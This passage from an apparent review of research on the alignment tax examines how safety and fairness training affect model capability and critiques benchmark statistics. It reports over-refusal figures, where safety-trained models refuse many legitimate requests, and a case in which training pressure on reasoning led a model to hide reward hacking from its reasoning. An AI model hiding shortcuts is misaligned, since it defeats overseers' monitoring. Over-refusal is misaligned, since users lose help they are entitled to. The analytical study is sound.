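A bigger difficulty is that a model that practises maths and programming problems during safety training may improve at them, which can hide a loss caused by the rest of the training. The researchers' derivation correctly accounts for this by comparing each step with a step that trains on reasoning alone, but the main results compare the finished model with the starting one. When the researchers left out the reasoning problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score fell further, to 30.1%, and its score on the maths test MATH-500 ended 2.2 points below where it had started. The safety training therefore did reduce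 reasoning performance, and the extra practice offset part of the loss.

The tax formula in *SAVeR²* covers only reasoning tasks, so a finding that the tax has been eliminated doesn't account for *over-refusal*, the refusal of legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of such requests before safety training and 47.7% after it. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3% but lowered the safety score by about three points. The near-perfect safety scores in the paper's main comparison match those of the version trained without the harmless examples, which refused almost half of the legitimate requests.

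### Checklists and pretraining

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, replaced the single score of an ordinary reward model with a checklist of 167 questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model writes a draft, criticises it and writes a revision, and a judge model then answers the checklist for both versions. The basic reward for each version is

r = min(s_harmless, average of the three scores)

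so an excellent answer that is also harmful still gets a low reward. The training adds a bonus when the revision beats the draft.

The researchers report that the safety gains come "at virtually no cost" to core abilities. They started with a model whose safety training had been removed. Training raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 4.09%, and its scores on two other tests stayed the same or improved. It also refused fewer than 1% of harmless requests. A version trained with DPO for eight times as many steps came within 0.15% of the same GSM8K score, so the maths gain doesn't seem to depend on the checklist.

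The alignment tax of this method is mainly extra computing. Each update involved scoring five answers to each of 16 prompts on 167 questions. By the researchers' formula, that takes 13,360 calls to the judge per update, or more than 1.3 million over the 100 updates. Dineen and colleagues acknowledge that this overhead is substantial. The finished model also writes three texts where an ordinary model writes a single answer. If all three are about the same length, the tax would be roughly 200% by Leike's measure of extra inference compute, regardless of the maths score.

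*Alignment Pretraining* tested a much earlier intervention, using models with 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch. For some models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents, such as news stories and research papers, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well. Each model was then given thousands of scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned. The model trained without these documents chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and the model trained with them chose it 9% of the time. On scenarios that the documents didn't cover, the rates were 40% and 6%.

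This experiment has a proper control, a model trained on nearly the same text without the added documents. After both models went through the same later training, the researchers compared them on seven capability tests.

| Model | Average | MMLU | ARC Easy | PIQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added documents | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Documents added throughout | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
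| Documents added in roughly the last tenth | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Documents added at the very end | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.36 |

The researchers call this a "minimal safety tax". The average loss of two to four points is small compared with the improvement in behaviour, but some individual losses were larger. PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, offers two answers per question, so guessing would score about 0.50. A fall from 0.66 to 0.55 therefore removes more than two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. The researchers also describe MMLU scores as largely consistent, although two of the three versions lost six points.

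The researchers reasonably suggest that part of the loss may come from disturbing a good mixture of training text. Other people had already tuned the ordinary text to do well on several of these tests, so adding almost anything to it might lower the scores. If so, better synthetic documents might avoid that part of the loss. Chance could also explain some of it. Each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, so the researchers could not repeat the training to measure how much the scores vary.

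### When the loss is a refusal

Tests on maths and programming problems can miss much of what safety training changes, because such problems rarely give a model reason to refuse. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) put 864 questions from two large opinion surveys to 26 models and compared the answers with those of people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. They define the safety tax as the refusal rate on sensitive questions, such as those about homosexuality, domestic violence or religious tolerance, minus the refusal rate on everyday ones. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the everyday ones, a tax of 11.5 percentage points. ALLaM, a model built specially for Arabic, had the highest tax, at 37.6 points.

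This subtraction compares two kinds of question, so it can't show by itself that training caused the refusals. The stronger evidence comes from OLMo-3 32B, an open model available at successive stages of its training. It refused 9.3% of the sensitive questions after supervised fine-tuning, 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after a final round of reinforcement learning. Meanwhile the accuracy of the answers it did give rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and stayed there, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the survey average. Someone who scored only the answers would have reported a negative tax. (These stages mix safety examples with other training, so the safety part need not explain the whole rise.)

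The models seem to have relevant knowledge even when they refuse to answer. When a model refused, Zahraei and colleagues looked at the probabilities it had assigned to the possible answers. These matched the survey results slightly better than the answers that models gave freely, with scores of 0.718 and 0.690. A user who gets a refusal loses the benefit of that knowledge.

Across 17 models, the correlation between model size and this tax was 0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero. This differs from what Bai and colleagues found for test scores, and it is a reason not to assume that larger models will avoid every form of the tax. But GPT-5 had almost no tax and gave the most accurate answers on sensitive questions, so safety training doesn't have to cause frequent refusals.

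Not every refusal is clearly a loss. One of the everyday questions asks how important family is in your life, and a model can reasonably decline to answer because it has no family. The sensitive group also has only 29 questions, which the researchers chose because they expected safety training to target them.

### When the loss depends on the language

An average can also hide differences in how much users lose. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four large open models with versions that had their safety training removed. The researchers gave both versions harmless questions that sound risky, in English and five other languages, and asked GPT-5-mini which answer was more helpful. They measured the loss for each language as the share of comparisons that the version without safety training won.

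For Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 3 27B, the alignment tax was higher in the other languages than in English. Refusals explained most of the difference on the questions closest to the boundary of what is acceptable, but little of it on milder questions. There, the safety-trained model and the model it was compared with both answered, but the judge found the safety-trained model's answer less practical or less complete. Counting refusals would not have detected this drop in quality.

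Qwen3 32B showed the opposite pattern, with an alignment tax of 57.4% in English and an average of 47.9% in four other languages. Yoon and colleagues explain that its safety training often failed to take effect outside English, so speakers of other languages kept the more helpful answers but got less protection from harmful ones. Judging the model by the tax alone would therefore make it look better in the languages where its safety training worked less well.

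The researchers then ran a more controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a pretrained Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters on the same 60,000 multilingual examples. One copy also got 20,000 safety examples in English, and the other got 20,000 ordinary examples. The alignment tax was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in the other languages. This supports the method, because it reproduces the pattern from Qwen3 32B without removing a model's safety training. It doesn't support the study's headline finding that the tax is higher for non-English speakers. Here it was lower for them, as one would expect when the safety examples are only in English.

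These percentages also don't measure a drop in performance. If two models were equally good and the judge never declared a tie, each would win about half of the comparisons, and the measure would be about 50%. A result of 41.6% may therefore mean that the safety-trained model was better. The measure is more useful for comparing languages than for deciding whether safety training makes a model worse, provided the languages have similar numbers of ties.

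Yoon and colleagues couldn't include commercial models because the experiment requires access to a model's parameters. For the systems most people use, usually only the developers can run a before-and-after test.

### Who finds no tax

Papers that propose a method tend to report an alignment tax for other methods and almost none for their own. As a check on this pattern, the table shows results from the two papers that ran several alternative methods on the same models. Each figure is the average change across that paper's capability tests.

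| Paper and model | Other methods | Paper's own method |
|---|---|---|
| *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Qwen2.5 7B | Losses of 2.4 to 14.1 | Loss of 1.9 |
| *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Llama 3.1 8B | Losses of 1.1 to 16.6 | Loss of 1.4 |
| *SAVeR²*, 1.5 billion parameters | Gain of 0.1 to loss of 2.5 | Gain of 1.5 |
| *SAVeR²*, 7 billion parameters | Losses of 2.0 to 5.6 | Loss of 0.7 |
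| *SAVeR²*, 14 billion parameters | Losses of 0.8 to 9.0 | Gain of 0.5 |

The paper's own method, projection, performed best in four of the five rows. On Llama, averaging the parameters and mixing in general data both preserved slightly more of the model's ability than projection did, but left it less safe.

The other two method papers fit the pattern less well. In *QA-LIGN*, the longer DPO run did about as well at maths as the new method. *Alignment Pretraining* reports a larger drop in average score for its own method than for filtering out text about AI, which lowered the average by one point. The paper optimistically calls its method's drop "minimal", but readers can check that word against the scores printed beside it.

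Honest progress would produce some of this pattern. People invent new methods to fix the faults of old ones, so a successful new method should have a lower tax. But a method that performs worse than the alternatives is also less likely to become a paper. Researchers know their own method best and will spend longer adjusting it than somebody else's. They also choose the tests, and it is natural to choose those that measure the problem they set out to solve.

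Some methods designed to make models safe without making them less useful have done poorly when other teams tested them. RealSafe-R1 and R1-Act are both attempts to reduce the safety tax on reasoning models. In the tests for *SAVeR²*, RealSafe-R1 refused 65% of harmless requests that looked harmful, and R1-Act refused about half. STAIR, which was also meant to keep models helpful, cut Qwen's IFEval score from 64.3 to 27.0 in the tests for *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. But both teams were promoting a competing method, and may have used settings that didn't suit the older ones. A replication by a team with no method of its own would be stronger evidence than results from either a method's inventors or their competitors.

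*Safety Tax* and the papers by Yoon and colleagues and by Zahraei and colleagues are the studies that set out to measure the alignment tax without a new training method to promote, and all of them found one. They aren't neutral either, since a paper about a hidden alignment tax depends on finding one.

### Is some loss inevitable?

Reviewers of this literature disagree about whether safety training must reduce a model's general performance. In Wang and colleagues' definition of the safety tax, safety training "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". They trace the idea to older research on image recognition, where training a system to resist deliberately misleading pictures made it less accurate on ordinary ones. They say published remedies still leave a slight loss. *EvalSafetyGap*, which reviews 373 studies, warns against "an assumption of unavoidable utility loss".

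The second position is easier to defend. Putting "inevitably" into the definition assumes an answer to a question that experiments can settle, which is the same mistake as defining alignment so that it always helps. If the measure is an average test score, the larger models in Bai and colleagues' study are counterexamples to inevitability. Two of the three smaller models in *SAVeR²* would be too, but the practice problems make that comparison unclear. The case for inevitability is stronger if every ability counts. In three of the four recent method papers, at least one published capability score fell even with the new method. The exception is *QA-LIGN*, which published only three capability scores.

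## How benchmark comparisons can hide a cost

A before-and-after experiment can mislead even when researchers report every score honestly. The safety test may measure capability instead of safety, the capability test may have too few questions to show a loss, or the researchers may process the scores in a way that creates the result.

### Safety tests that track capability

*Safetywashing* means presenting a gain in general capability as progress in safety. It can falsely suggest a win-win. If a "safety" benchmark mostly measures how capable a model is, a developer that trains a bigger model will see its safety and capability scores rise together, because both mostly measure capability.

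Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, worked out which benchmarks have this problem:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, and put all the tests on the same scale.
2. They found the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. Each model's weighted sum became its capability score.
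3. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 100% means the same order and −100% the reverse order.

The 12 capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with capabilities is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 40% as low.

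| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good conversation, as a language model judges it | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33.2% |
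| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks closely track capability. ETHICS is an example because it tests whether a model knows what people consider wrong, and a model can know that something is wrong and still do it. The strongly negative figure for WMDP is less alarming than it looks, since WMDP is a knowledge test with inverted scores. A model that knows more biology will score lower almost by definition.

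The formula a benchmark uses can matter as much as the subject it tests. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, so a company could report better "calibration" after only making its model more accurate.

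A high correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is unrelated to safety. More capable models may repeat fewer misconceptions, which is good for their users. But that improvement would have come anyway as models became more capable, so it doesn't show the trade-offs of a deliberate safety measure. The percentages are also dated, since they come from models of the Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x22B generation.

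### What later comparisons found

The closest follow-up is about agents, meaning AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of agents at work and decide which are unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

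2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690

which beats five of the 21 models with valid results. All five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent, and the program can't.

Whether R-Judge "measures capability" also depends on how it is scored. Its F1 score had a correlation of +0.76 with MMLU, while its specificity, the share of safe records that a model recognises as safe, had a correlation of +0.16.

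An agent benchmark can also make a weak model look safe. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails gets credit for safety. The safest of 18 models by this measure was Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest in the group on hard science questions. It may have refused more often, or it may have been bad at the tasks. If incompetence explains some of these scores, AgentHarm will tend to show a trade-off between safety and capability even if safeguards don't reduce capability. That result would help someone who wants to argue that making models safer makes them less capable.

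Wang and colleagues nearly reported a different kind of trade-off, but it disappeared when they included more models. Across their first seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm did worse at recognising safe records, with a correlation of −0.64. An obvious interpretation is that cautious models mistake safe records for dangerous ones. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Seven models are far too few to show whether safety and usefulness conflict.

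On newer models the relation between capability and safe behaviour looks weak. *PropensityBench* (2025), which scores how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of the models. In Wang and colleagues' tests, more capable models were better at customer-service tasks (+0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 when the comparison was extended to 40 models, though the data are too noisy to show that the relation really changed. Among models with similar capability scores, safety also varied by developer, which is some evidence that safety depends on what developers do and doesn't follow automatically from capability.

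### "No significant drop" is not "no drop"

Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly before safety training, and the researchers test the trained version on another 500. Chance alone can make the two scores differ. The 95% interval on the difference is about

±1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = ±0.05

or five percentage points either way. If the trained model scores 77%, the researchers can truthfully write that they found no statistically significant drop, although their best estimate is a loss of three points.

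A test this small would detect a real one-point drop only about 6% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the researchers would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01² ≈ 25,000

questions for each version of the model. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% standard for significance, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the drop they want to detect would quadruple the number of questions.

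Many of the differences in the training experiments were only a point or two. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations, warns that chance can often explain a two-point gap even on a benchmark with a few thousand questions. In one public leaderboard comparing several models, a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant. Most papers don't give readers a way to judge whether a gap is due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

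Even published error bars may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A published interval of ±5 points should then have been between about ±8 and ±13.

### Asking both versions the same questions

The easiest way to get more information from a benchmark is to give both versions of the model the same questions and compare their results on each one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this, and also recommends calculating beforehand whether a test is large enough for its purpose.

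It works because most questions tell the researchers nothing about the difference. If both versions get a question right, or both get it wrong, it doesn't matter how hard the question was. Only the questions on which they disagree count. To have the same 80% chance of detecting a one-point drop, researchers need roughly

7.84 × (share of questions on which the versions disagree) / 0.01²

questions. Two unrelated models that each get 80% right will disagree on about 32% of questions, which gives 25,000 again. But a model and its safety-trained copy are closely related. If they disagree on only 6%, about 4,700 questions will do.

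Suppose the model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly before safety training and 390 after, a drop of two percentage points. If the two scores are treated as separate tests, a drop at least this large would happen by chance about 22% of the time. But suppose the question-by-question results show that the model lost 20 answers it used to get right and gained 10 it used to get wrong. If safety training had made no difference, each of those 30 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and 20 or more losses would happen just under 5% of the time. The same drop is now fairly good evidence of a real loss. This method, the one-sided form of McNemar's test, needs the results for each question, so a reader who sees only the two averages can't use it.

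*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) applies this test to changes that make models cheaper to run, where researchers have often called a difference of up to 2% negligible. It also reports that answers often change even when nobody has altered the model, and that reasoning models' accuracy has moved by as much as 9% after changes that should have made no difference. Comparing a single run before safety training with a single run after can therefore show a false loss or miss a real one, which is a reason to repeat the measurement.

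### Non-inferiority tests

Failing to find a loss is weak evidence that there is none, because a poorly designed experiment can miss a real loss. A *non-inferiority test* requires researchers to show that any loss is acceptably small. They first decide the largest loss they would accept, called the margin. They then calculate a 90% interval for the loss, and they may call the new version "non-inferior" only if the whole interval lies below the margin. An experiment with too few questions fails this test because its interval is too wide.

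Here is how four hypothetical results would fare with a margin of three points.

| Result | Estimated loss | Top of the 90% interval | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 separate questions each, both versions score 80% | 0 | 4.2 | No |
| Same 500 questions, 15 lost and 15 gained | 0 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Same 500 questions, 20 lost and 10 gained | 2 | 3.8 | No |
| Same 10,000 questions, 350 lost and 250 gained | 1 | 1.4 | Yes |

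In the first row, the scores are identical, but the claim fails because the test was too small to rule out a loss of four points. In the last row, the claim passes although the loss is almost certainly real. "Non-inferior" means that the loss is smaller than the margin, so a developer that passes the test can say that its safety measure lowers the score by less than three points, but not that it doesn't lower the score at all.

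Whether a safeguard passes then depends on the margin. A three-point margin allows 15% more mistakes for a model that starts at 80%, and 60% more for one that starts at 95%. Small losses can also add up. If a developer introduces five safeguards and compares each new version only with the one before, all five could pass while the model loses almost 15 points in total.

Researchers should also choose the margin before they see the results, since otherwise they can pick one just large enough to pass. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), which compares compressed versions of programming models, uses a margin of three points, or about 16 of its 542 tasks. The paper discloses that the researchers chose this margin after seeing the data. Even with this margin, two of the model sizes narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold, with p-values of 0.051 after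 correction for testing several sizes. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026), also about compressed models, proposes that researchers state in advance the smallest drop their comparison could detect. The same rule would suit papers on safety training and would add only a sentence to each.

### Dividing both scores by the same number

Researchers can also accidentally make two scores agree through the way they process them. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared reasoning with truthfulness in families of pretrained models. In the Pythia family, eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the larger models did better on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, and worse on TruthfulQA. The correlation was −0.989. Amin calls this an alignment tax, although these models had no safety training.

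Amin then divided every score by the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each piece of text, and the correlation became +0.963. The correlations for four other families also went from negative to strongly positive. Amin concluded that the tax is "a projection artifact" that disappears after accounting for width, and that developers could reduce it by building wider models.

However, dividing by width would produce a positive correlation in almost any case like this. Three invented models, each twice as wide as the last, illustrate the problem.

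| Width | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Reasoning ÷ width | Truthfulness ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 48 | 30 | 48 |
| 2 | 45 | 42 | 22.5 | 21 |
| 4 | 60 | 36 | 15 | 9 |

The original scores have a correlation of −1. Dividing both by width changes the correlation to +0.98, even though truthfulness still gets worse as reasoning improves. Both new columns fall because width grows faster than either score changes, so the new correlation mostly reflects the shared division by width. If all three models had scored 40 for truthfulness, the correlation would still have been +0.98. The calculation can't show that the two abilities help each other, because it gives the same result whether truthfulness falls or stays the same.

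Amin acknowledges that dividing bounded scores "by a shared growing denominator can induce spurious positive correlation". The paper also offers evidence that doesn't use ratios. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, Amin measured how similar the model's internal activity was on reasoning prompts and on truthfulness prompts. The similarity fell from 0.725 to 0.639 at the output stage, and a wider output stage raised it to 0.805. This makes a bottleneck at that stage plausible, but it concerns internal activity in one model, and the output stage had the opposite effect in a smaller and a larger Pythia model. It also doesn't fix the ratio problem behind the +0.963 figure. A better test would compare models of different widths with the same parameter count and training data.

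Amin's case that the conflict isn't inevitable is better supported by the raw scores, which rise together in larger models and in some small ones trained on carefully selected text. But Ren and colleagues found that TruthfulQA also tracked capability in their pretrained models, at 69.7%, so the "alignment bonus" may partly be two capability scores rising together. For the newest models, Amin reports a correlation of +0.72 between a programming test and a science test, neither of which measures alignment.

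Adjusting benchmark results before comparing them is sometimes justified. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages and found that attacks succeeded less often where a model's MMLU score was higher, a correlation of −0.47. When the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlation nearly disappeared, at −0.03. Both figures are correct. Some models and languages do better than others on both MMLU and safety, but a model isn't noticeably safer in the languages it handles unusually well. Someone who wanted to claim that capability brings safety could quote only the first figure.

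A useful check is to run the whole calculation on a case where the answer is known. For example, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. In Amin's case, testing the calculation with a made-up truthfulness score that never changed would have exposed the problem.

### A safety score that improved for the wrong reason

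Training can also spoil a measurement by teaching a model to hide what the measurement is meant to detect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes this happening in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. The run involved *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high training score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Google analysed the run to estimate the effect of putting direct training pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning.

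By the end of the run, the model discussed shortcuts much less openly, with hacking-related wording in its reasoning down 61%, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). A developer that judged safety by reading the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions had risen by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them had risen from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

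The 61% refers to wording, not to the number of shortcuts. If shortcuts became 26% more common and the share that the model mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, the number it mentioned fell by only about 10%. The wording count therefore overstated the drop in shortcuts that the model mentioned and missed the rise in those it didn't.

The main drawback of this pressure was that people could rely less on the reasoning to see what the model was doing. A maths or programming benchmark wouldn't have shown this, and might even have rewarded the shortcuts. Google found the problem by examining the solutions separately from the reasoning.

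## Fairness, interpretability and privacy against accuracy

Besides safety, the goals of AI ethics include treating groups of people fairly, letting people understand how a system reaches its answers, and keeping its training data private. Much of the research on how these properties affect accuracy concerns small models that score people for bail, loans or public benefits. These models are simple enough that researchers can answer part of the question mathematically.

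### Why a fairness rule can't raise measured accuracy

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 60 would repay a loan, and 100 from group B, of whom 40 would. Its model predicts perfectly who will repay, so the lender approves those 100 people. A regulator then demands *statistical parity*, meaning the same approval rate in both groups. If the lender approves 50 people from each, it turns away 10 in group A who would have repaid and lends to 10 in group B who won't. That makes 20 mistakes among 200 applicants, so accuracy falls from 100% to 90%, and no other shared approval rate would give higher accuracy.

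The general argument is short. A developer picks the most accurate rule from the set M of all rules that its type of model can express. A fairness constraint leaves only a smaller set F, and the best rule on a shorter list can't beat the best rule on the full one. If A(f) is the accuracy of rule f,

max{A(f) : f in F} ≤ max{A(f) : f in M}

Like a minimum level of safety, a fairness, interpretability or privacy constraint lowers accuracy unless one of the most accurate rules already meets it. This assumes that the developer uses the same data and type of model with or without the constraint, and finds the best rule in each case.

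The loss of accuracy also depends on what the regulator means by fairness. *Equal opportunity* requires the lender to approve the same share of good borrowers in each group. The perfect model already approves all of them, so this rule would not reduce its accuracy.

### A measured cost and a negligible one

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, applied this reasoning to pretrial detention. They proved that, for a given number of detentions, the safest rule for the public applies one risk threshold to every defendant. The safest rule that satisfies statistical parity or equal false positive rates generally needs a different threshold for each racial group. Unless those thresholds coincide, meeting either fairness criterion reduces public safety.

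The estimated loss is based on the records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. It assumes rules that detain 30% of defendants and is measured against a rule that considers only safety.

| Fairness rule | Detainees whom the safety-only rule would release | Estimated rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (statistical parity) | 17% | 9% |
| Equal detention rates among people who would not commit a violent crime | 14% | 7% |
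| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The safety-only rule harms people too. It would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among those who didn't go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of black defendants and 14% of white ones.

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) reported a much more encouraging result in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied four programmes that can help only a limited number of cases: mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail in Kansas, housing inspections in San Jose, support for students likely to drop out in El Salvador, and advice for school fundraising projects. A model ranks the cases, and the programme selects those at the top. Accuracy here is *precision*, the share of selected cases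 that turn out to have the problem. Fairness means equal *recall*, which requires the programme to reach the same share of cases with the problem in each group.

The disparities were large before correction. In Kansas, recall was 50% higher for white people than for others. The researchers then used past data to set a separate threshold for each group and tested the thresholds on later data. Recall became much more equal, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings.

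The paper reports no significant difference in precision. This is weaker evidence than passing a non-inferiority test, but the measured changes were tiny. Across all the models in the first Kansas experiment, precision fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points.

### How both results can hold

Part of the disagreement comes from the different units. Suppose a court detains 300 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of the 700 it releases commit a violent crime. A 9% rise would mean about six more violent offenders, lowering precision among the 300 detainees by about two percentage points. That is still a larger drop than Rodolfa and colleagues found, but the gap is much smaller than it looks when one result is reported as "9%" and the other as "negligible".

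The two studies also chose different fairness measures and different places to draw the line. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that a programme with few places selects from the top of the ranking, where cases with the problem are common on both sides of the threshold. Swapping a few people across it then changes little. They expect higher costs where a programme has more places, or where the data predict need much less well for one group. (In Kansas, though, precision barely changed at any list size they tried.)

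Room for improvement in the models probably also helps limit the loss of precision. The theorem compares the best possible rules, while Rodolfa and colleagues used ordinary models that hadn't been trained to maximise precision at the top of the list. If such a model underrates one group's risk, a separate threshold for that group corrects an error and can offset some of the loss.

Biased records can make a fairness rule appear to reduce accuracy when it actually improves it. Suppose that 60 of the 100 people in each group would repay, but the lender's records wrongly list 36 of group B's good borrowers as defaulters. The model's data distinguish these 60 people from the rest of group B but don't show which of them have false records. Approving all 60 would contradict the records 36 times, and refusing them all only 24 times, so the most accurate rule on the records refuses everyone in group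 B. Equal opportunity forbids this if the lender approves the good borrowers in group A. The most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity approves all 60. Switching to it lowers accuracy from 88% to 82% when measured against the records, but raises it from 70% to 100% when measured against who would actually repay.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that an equal-opportunity constraint can recover the most accurate classifier in this way under several kinds of bias. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) notes that the proof assumes a simplified population, random errors and an amount of bias that meets certain conditions. An advocate who relies on the proof therefore needs evidence that the records contain roughly this kind of error. The Florida study is a plausible candidate because its data count arrests, not crimes.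 If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the study overstates how much accuracy is lost to fairness, but the arrest records can't show by how much.

### Where better predictions are also fairer

American property tax is the clearest recent case of slack. Counties tax homes in proportion to their estimated value, and crude estimates tend to be too close to the average. Owners of cheap homes therefore pay too much and owners of expensive homes pay too little, so more accurate estimates should make the tax fairer.

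In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) tested for a trade-off between accuracy and fairness using data on 26 million home sales. When they gave a simple prediction model more facts about each home, both measures changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. In a more realistic test, they added neighbourhood census data to counties' existing assessments. Of 1,619 counties, 229 improved on both measures and nine showed a trade-off. In the rest, at least one measure did not change significantly.

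This doesn't contradict the argument about shorter lists, because new data lengthen the list of possible rules. The reform was also meant to improve accuracy, and fairness improved with it, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a developer imposes a fairness constraint. Smith and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for assessors who are already close to the Pareto frontier. Even in property tax, greater accuracy can reduce fairness. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appeal against their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth, and successful appeals mostly correct overestimates on expensive homes.

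*Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) shows how a regulator can test for a "less discriminatory alternative", an algorithm that is at least as accurate for both groups but divides errors more fairly. Such an algorithm exists only if the current one falls short of the fairness-accuracy frontier. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) offers a related test that can also check for improvements of a given size.

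However, some of the distance to the frontier can be closed only with more data, which costs money. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) show in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that a model built from limited data will generally fall short of the balance its designer chose, and that the shortfall can increase one group's errors while reducing the other's.

*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) found on four standard datasets that accuracy stayed fairly stable under light fairness constraints and dropped visibly under strong ones. One would expect this near a smooth peak in accuracy, where small changes to a model reduce accuracy only slightly and larger changes reduce it more.

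### When two kinds of fairness conflict

Some apparent conflicts between fairness and accuracy are conflicts between two kinds of fairness. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use, labelled black defendants who didn't reoffend as risky more than twice as often as white defendants who didn't reoffend. Yet its scores were *calibrated*: a given score implied about the same risk for both groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants who scored seven were arrested again.

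Kleinberg and colleagues proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that a calibrated score can't also have the same average for both groups' reoffenders and the same average for both groups' non-reoffenders, except in special cases such as perfect prediction or groups with equal overall risk. Suppose half of group A and a fifth of group B score 80, meaning an 80% chance of reoffending, and everyone else scores 20, meaning a 20% chance. Among people who won't reoffend, the average score is then 32 in group A and about 24 in group B.

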